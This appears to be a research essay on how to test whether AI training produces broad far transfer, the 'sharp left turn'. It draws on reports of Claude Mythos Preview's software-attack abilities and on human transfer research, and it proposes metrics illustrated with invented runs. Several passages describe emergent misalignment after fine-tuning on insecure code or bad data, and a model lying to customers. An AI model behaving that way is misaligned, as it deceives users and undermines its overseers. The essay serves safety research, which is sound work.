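In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but released it only to selected partners because it was so good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's own results. The company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn weaknesses in the Firefox browser into working attacks and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

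The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and that it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

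AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the trend predicted. It is harder to say by how much, because the tests were too easy to find Mythos Preview's limit. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

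Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. AISI's finding therefore holds on a wider set of tests.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, responded to a different measurement, of how long a software task Mythos Preview could complete. He objected that the measurement covered only software development, and added that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which he called a broader measure.

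Marcus's source was a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch hadn't published a score for the model at that point. A reader of Todd's essay explained that Naam had taken values from Anthropic's version of the index and tried to convert them to Epoch's scale. Anthropic warns that its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because few models and tests connect the two sets of data. His claim is plausible, but it depends on this conversion.

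Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same values. Using an index of hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, it calculated that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the recent period is taken to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise argues that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

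Both readings could be right, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Naam also compared it with models from OpenAI and Google. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 7 points in six months, and a company that started 4 points behind catches up. Its models have improved by 11 points, more than one and a half times as fast as the industry's best, even though the industry hasn't sped up. Anthropic also says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker, and that most of the benchmarks it used were too easy to give a precise measurement of the model.

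Another broad comparison fits Marcus's view better. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. AISI calculated from METR's data that this length had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months.

Within cybersecurity, too, the gain was uneven. Epoch sees clear evidence of a leap in building attacks that exploit software weaknesses, but not in finding the weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses reported by 21 organisations rose sharply after the release, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

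On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash software using a known weakness, *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview almost exactly on trend, at 83.1 per cent against 81.8 for GPT-5.5. Epoch suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest meaningful score on this test, which would hide a real lead. Still, a researcher who looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that nothing unusual had happened, whereas the Firefox experiment alone might have led them to expect dramatic advances in every field.

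### Did anyone train the skill?

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI came to a similar view about the field as a whole after GPT-5.5 performed about as well. If they are right, this is one of the best real examples of Claim 1, because the model performed impressively in a domain nobody had optimised it for.

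But outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained the model on, and its pretraining data probably included a lot about computer security. Coding and hacking are also closely related. A programmer who repairs a weakness has to understand how it could cause harm, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and attacking software. It is much less surprising for practice at coding to improve hacking than it would be for it to improve persuasion.

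It is also unclear why a general improvement would help cybersecurity so much more than other fields. Part of the reason may be that an attack fails if any step fails. On AISI's simulated network, the average number of completed steps rose by less than 40 per cent, but the number of complete attacks went from none to three in ten. This can't easily explain Epoch's result, because Epoch's method allows for benchmarks on which scores rise steeply, and Epoch still found a gain well above the trend. Anthropic may have trained the model on more relevant material than its account suggests, or cybersecurity may depend more than other fields on whatever improved.

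Either way, the case doesn't fit a strict version of Claim 1a, because one group of abilities rose much more than the broad measures did. Developers who relied on a general index could have missed a dangerous new skill.

All but one of these comparisons are between finished models. The exception is AISI's test of two versions of Mythos Preview. The later version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. Anthropic could run the same two versions on tests of law, medicine and bookkeeping to see whether those abilities changed at the same time.

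## How much cross-domain transfer would an experiment need to show?

Nobody seems to have published a standard for how much transfer an analogue of the sharp left turn has to show. The definition on the discussion forum LessWrong refers to many domains, but neither it nor Claim 1 specifies how many. Any figure is therefore a proposal, but the claims do determine what to measure. Claim 1 concerns how far abilities spread, Claim 1a whether they arrive together, and Claim 2 what happens to alignment in the domains they reach. To test any of these, a researcher first needs a list of domains excluded from training.

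### Choosing the domains

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether practice at one thing makes people better at another. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, distinguish near transfer, such as studying algebra to improve at geometry, from far transfer, such as studying algebra to improve at Chinese. Many other cases are hard to classify. According to Dinsmore et al. (2014), a review of research from 2003 to 2009 found that studies of transfer often didn't define it.

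In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that the debate over transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. They described nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the one a person learnt. Three concern what the person carries over: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement, and how much they must remember unaided. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether other people are involved, and the medium, such as speech or writing.

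The education writer David Didau gives the example of pupils who use what they learnt in history lessons in the exam hall, but fail to apply their skill at analysing historical sources to a literary text. They have transferred their learning to a new place but not to a new subject. A single figure for transfer would hide this difference, and Barnett and Ceci considered it misguided to estimate one.

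A language model has no classroom to leave, but several of these dimensions still apply to it. Suppose a researcher trains a model on algebra problems with short answers. A simple way to score the distance to another domain is to add up points for four differences:

- Knowledge: 1 point if the domain uses related knowledge, as physics does, or 2 if it uses unrelated knowledge.
- Form: 1 point if the model has to produce something other than a short answer, such as a contract.
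- Length: 1 point if the work takes a long series of steps instead of a single reply.
- People: 1 point if success depends on how someone else responds.

Physics problems then have a distance of 1, medical or philosophy questions 2, and managing a project with a simulated team the maximum of 5. The scale is crude, because a change of form and a change in length may not be equally hard to generalize across.

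The researcher also has to avoid choosing domains that all depend on the same ability. The list of domains in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, can help. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its proficiency at them. Its ten equally weighted domains, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

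Across ten equally weighted domains, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. Of the 30 extra points, 7 came from on-the-spot reasoning and 6 each from mathematics and hearing, while three domains, including the storage of long-term memories, didn't improve. A model could also score 50 per cent with full marks in five domains and none in the rest. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total for judging breadth.

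These domains are mental abilities, whereas Soares is concerned with fields where a system could reshape the world, such as engineering. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that definitions of this type leave out autonomous agency, which a system would need to act in the world by itself. A reasonable compromise is to choose held-out domains from practical fields and use the list of ten abilities to check that those domains don't all require the same ones.

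### What brain training did for people

Experiments on people suggest that far transfer is hard to produce. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined the results of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in total. The participants had trained their working memory, played video games, or learnt music or chess, in the hope of improving their thinking in general. The researchers measured the benefit as

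effect = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) ÷ standard deviation before training

On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.30 would be worth 4.5 points. These are the average effects of working-memory training:

| Tested on | All studies | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
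| Reasoning, language and other abilities (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.01 |

People in an active control group do another demanding activity instead of the training. *Up, down, and all around?* explains that without this group, researchers can't tell whether people improved because of the training, because they had taken the tests before, or because they felt more motivated. The average effect of music lessons on other abilities was 0.19 in all the studies, but only 0.03 in those with active control groups.

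Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from this kind of training doesn't exist. They criticise a paper in which 48 researchers in the field argued that each type of training should have its own pattern of effects. In Gobet and Sala's analysis, the far-transfer results of different programmes varied no more than expected by chance. A more cautious review, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, examined trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. It found no convincing evidence of a lasting benefit, but the trials were too few and too weak to rule one out.

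Models may transfer skills more than people do. Reinforcement learning on games raised one small model's algebra score by more than 20 points, although some of that gain probably came from better use of abilities it already had. The human results are still a good reason to require a proper control group before accepting evidence of far transfer.

Humans are the only example of general intelligence that Soares gives, yet practising one thing does little for their other abilities. This is a puzzle for anyone who uses transfer to detect generality. Sala and colleagues suggest that people who excel in several fields do so because they learn each one faster and better than others do, rather than because one field helped with the next. An AI system could be general in the same way. Practising chess might teach it nothing about law, but it might still be able to master law from a few books.

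A researcher should therefore test the model twice in each held-out domain, first without preparation, as Claim 1 requires, and then on similar tasks after it has read a fixed amount of study material in its prompt. If training had improved only the model's ability to learn, its score might rise on the prepared test and stay the same on the unprepared one.

### Naming the domains before training

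The researcher should settle the held-out domains, their distances from the training domain and the tests before training begins. Suppose training has no effect on eight held-out domains, and the model answers about half the questions in each correctly. If the researcher tests each domain with 100 questions before training and 100 new ones after, each has about a 22 per cent chance of appearing to gain more than 5 points by luck. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is about 86 per cent, so a researcher who chooses which domain to report after seeing the scores will usually find a gain. With 1,600 questions per test, the chance of at least one such gain falls to about 2 per cent.

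People are also good at explaining such accidents. Gobet and Sala describe a textbook exercise in which a computer randomly generated the results of 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, all from a single true correlation of 0.33. The resulting correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and are significant in 83 per cent of the studies of large organisations but in only half of those of small ones. A reader who didn't know this could easily build a theory to explain the difference.

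Fixing the list also prevents the researcher from changing how the domains are divided. Suppose a model improves only at physics, one of eight domains. Without a fixed list, a researcher could split physics into mechanics, optics, heat and electricity, merge the other seven domains into "business" and "humanities", and report gains in four of six domains.

The review of training in older adults calls for "prespecified and independently verifiable transfer classifications", and AI researchers could adopt the same rule. But they shouldn't show the classifications to the people who train the model. shash42 points out in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers can now prepare a model for a test even if they know only what kind of test it is. Researchers could leave the classifications with someone outside the team until training ends. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it had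 an AI system propose alignment methods, by never showing the system one of the benchmarks it would use to judge the results.

Hiding the list doesn't remove a domain from the model's pretraining data. To test on domains absent from that data, the researcher would have to train a model from scratch on filtered text or invent domains that no existing text describes.

### Four measures

**Size** is how much a held-out domain improves because of the training:

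held-out gain = trained copy's change in score − control copy's change in score

The control copy serves as an active control group. It starts from the same model and uses the same amount of computing power, but receives different training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used such a control at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, with two models that shared 95 per cent of their training. If the control copy practises the same answer format with uninformative rewards, the subtraction also removes much of the gain from elicitation. The researcher should report the result in percentage points, because dividing it by the gain on the trained task can produce enormous figures when that gain is small, as happened with Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index.

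**Breadth** is the share of held-out domains whose gain exceeds a cut-off, such as 5 points.

**Distance** is how far the gains extend beyond the trained task. The researcher can use the distance scale to compare the average gain in nearby domains with the average in remote ones.

**Synchrony** is how close together in training the gains fall. For each domain that improves, the researcher finds the step at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, then calculates

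spread = (latest halfway step − earliest halfway step) ÷ total steps

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps. If the halfway steps all fall between 610 and 660, the spread is 5 per cent, so the abilities developed almost together. If they fall between 120 and 890, the spread is 77 per cent. A low spread supports Claim 1a but not necessarily Claim 1b, which requires a discrete transition. If eight abilities all improved at a constant rate throughout training, each would be halfway at step 500, and the spread would be zero without any jump.

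### Two invented runs

Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a model on algebra by different methods. The algebra score rises from 10 to 95 per cent in Run A and from 10 to 50 per cent in Run B. The researcher then subtracts the control copy's changes and gets the following gains, in percentage points.

| Held-out domain | Distance from algebra | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 3 | 0 | 14 |
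| Contract drafting | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Medical questions | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Physics problems | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Project management | 5 | −2 | 12 |
| Sales conversations | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Simulated laboratory | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Translation | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| **Average gain** | | **1.5** | **13** |
| **Domains gaining more than 5 points** | | **1 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Run B produced the more general gain, even though Run A gained more than twice as much on the trained task and would look much more dramatic on a graph of algebra scores. Run A's improvement extended only to physics, the nearest domain, and its other seven results add up to zero. Its average of 1.5 points is misleading, because no domain other than physics gained more than 1 point.

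Run B's gains are about the same at every distance, averaging 12.5 points at distances of 1 and 2, 13 at a distance of 3, and about 13.3 at 4 and 5. A common core of reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could removing a shared bottleneck, such as a tendency to give up before finishing a task.

The researcher could test this by telling the original model to keep going whenever it stopped early. If its scores rose by about 13 points, Run B's training had mainly made existing abilities easier to use.

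The table doesn't give the timing of Run B's gains, so it can't show whether they were synchronous. Synchrony has little meaning in Run A, because only physics gained more than 5 points.

### From a single-task jump to far transfer

The measures could sort results into four levels, from least to most transfer. In a **single-task jump**, no held-out domain improves by more than the cut-off. In **near transfer**, gains appear only at distances of 1 or 2, as in Run A. In **patchy far transfer**, gains appear in some domains at a distance of 3 or more. The highest level is **broad far transfer**, as in Run B.

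An experiment should reach the top of the ladder to count as an analogue of the capability half of the turn. A reasonable minimum would be to name eight or more domains in advance and find gains of more than 5 points in at least three quarters of them, including most of those at distances of 4 and 5. Requiring three quarters rather than all leaves room for a domain where the model has too little basic knowledge to benefit. Results lower on the ladder can still be informative, depending on which account of the threshold one accepts.

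| Account | Single-task jump | Near transfer | Patchy far transfer | Broad far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | An example of sudden learning | Little, since neighbouring fields often share methods | A hint that distant skills share something, worth tracing inside the model | Good evidence for an attractor well, though not that the system is near the dangerous level |
| Yudkowsky | Nothing about a core | Little more, as when driving red cars helps with blue ones | Weak evidence for a core | Strong evidence for a core, if elicitation can't explain the gains |
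| Ruthenis | Hidden machinery can take effect suddenly | The same | The model may have blended skills it already had | Suggestive, but he would still want to find the general mechanism inside the model |
| Byrnes | The training worked | The training worked | Judgement may carry over, if the domains have no answer key | The same, more widely, but not that the model can keep learning alone |
| Pope | What he expects | What he expects, because the data overlap | A challenge if the model's data didn't cover those domains | Strong evidence against his view, on the same condition |
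| Chollet | Local generalisation | Local generalisation, perhaps broad | Broad generalisation at most | A step towards extreme generalisation, if the tasks were new to the model and its developers |

The choice of domains affects how well an experiment tests each account. Testing Pope's view requires domains that are missing from the pretraining data, since otherwise he can attribute any gain to that data. Byrnes's account, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, concerns independent learning in any domain, so eight domains with automatic checkers would test it poorly, however large the gains.

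### Why alignment needs testing in the same domains

The sharp left turn is a failure of alignment in the domains that the new abilities extend to, so testing alignment only on algebra would miss it. An experiment should test both ability and alignment in each held-out domain. In sales conversations, for example, the researcher could measure how often the model persuades a simulated customer, and how often it lies to do so after being told to be honest.

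A model's score on one alignment test is a poor predictor of its score on another. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many such tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.11. But training in one domain can improve alignment in others. In one experiment, they devoted 5 per cent of a model's training to health conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness. The model then did better than a control model on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. Soares expects alignment training to generalise much less well than capabilities training, and this result is some evidence against that. However, the researchers didn't test whether alignment would keep up with a jump in capabilities.

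Lack of ability can also look like good alignment. A model that writes poor sales messages may rarely deceive anyone, so if training improves its writing, it may seem less honest only because it has become more competent. To separate changes in honesty from changes in skill, the researcher could give the model two finished replies, one honest and one deceptive, and ask which to send. Choosing doesn't require skill at writing sales messages, so the researcher can compare the model's answers before and after training.

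The pattern across domains helps identify the cause of a change. Physics is the only held-out domain that clearly improved in Run A. If the model became less honest about physics but not about the other seven domains, the loss of honesty would coincide with the new ability. If it became equally dishonest in all eight, general damage from training would be more likely. Every domain improved in Run B, so the researcher couldn't make this comparison and would have to rely on the control copy.

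### Bad behaviour can spread without ability

Emergent misalignment shows why a researcher can't infer a general capability gain from a broad change in behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code can make it give misaligned replies to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored".

Misalignment from training in one domain can transfer to another, and the amount can depend on the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on bad financial data raised a measure of misalignment on medical questions by 51 nats, while training on bad medical data raised it on financial questions by only 11. The distance between two domains therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much transfers.

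A tendency to give bad answers spread between finance and medicine, which are far enough apart for this to look like far transfer. But a model can give reckless medical advice without learning any medicine. A researcher who measured only behaviour could mistake a model that had become worse in eight domains for one that had become capable in eight domains and then misused its new abilities.

Some of the change may not come from the bad content. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. The researchers note that fine-tuning may make a model forget part of its earlier safety training. The misalignment also spread unevenly. Harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question, so a researcher who used only a few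 questions could badly misjudge the spread.

Ability and behaviour can change independently in other experiments too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on text written by a different model can damage its capabilities. It also reports that later training on harmless data could erase a behaviour that researchers had installed while preserving the model's capabilities. Researchers therefore have to measure both. An analogue of the sharp left turn has to show ability rising and alignment failing in the same held-out domains.

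### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

One could object that a 5-point gain and a three-quarters share are arbitrary thresholds. shash42 argues that generalisation is a continuous spectrum, so a yes-or-no verdict will always lose information. The number of successes also depends on the rule for what counts as one. Jagadeesh and colleagues' broader beneficial training improved results on 44 of 53 alignment tests, but the improvement was statistically significant on only 30.

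Some conclusions don't depend on the exact cut-off. Run B has eight successes at 5 points, six at 10 and two at 15, while Run A has one at 5, one at 10 and none at 15. Run B is ahead at all three cut-offs, so objecting to the 5-point rule is no reason to call Run A more general.

In other cases, the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose Run C gains 6 points in all eight domains, while Run D gains 30 points in four and nothing in the rest. With a 5-point cut-off, C succeeds in eight domains and D in four. With a 10-point cut-off, C succeeds in none and D still succeeds in four. C's gain is broader, but D's is larger. The researcher should publish all eight gains for each run so that readers can apply another rule, but should also commit to one rule beforehand so that the results don't influence the choice.

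Choosing the domains involves similar judgements, even when the researcher borrows the list from psychology. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from a list of 16 broad human abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A text-only model that scored 80 per cent on all its cognitive tests and zero on the sensorimotor one would get 40 per cent overall. A robot and a text-only model would therefore rank very differently under the two systems, though neither choice is a mistake.

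### Would the strictest test still be safe?

A more serious objection is that the more faithfully an experiment reproduces Claim 1, the closer it comes to creating the system that researchers wanted to study in miniature. A model that suddenly became good at engineering, persuasion and laboratory work would no longer be a harmless stand-in for that system.

However, a model can improve in many domains while remaining weak in them. If Run B's model started at 10 per cent in bookkeeping, it would finish at 24 per cent and still be bad at it. Researchers can look for broad gains among weak abilities, and can replace dangerous domains with harmless ones that make similar demands, such as a simulated laboratory with invented chemical rules.

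These precautions weaken the evidence. A sceptic could say that the invented domains are all one family of puzzles, like the new arithmetic tasks that the small models learn from examples. Yudkowsky could add that a weak model may have no general core, and that the worst alignment failures may appear only in dangerous systems.

Researchers could start with models too weak to cause harm and move to more capable ones in stages. They would set a maximum level of ability for each domain and stop training if the model exceeded it. They could use the same frequent tests that measure synchrony to decide when to stop. But if all eight abilities rose within 50 steps and the researchers tested every 100, the model could pass the limit before they noticed. Testing every 10 steps would make this less likely, but would require ten times as many tests. With the most capable models, even that might not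 be enough, and researchers would need to contain the model from the start as if they expected it to become dangerous.
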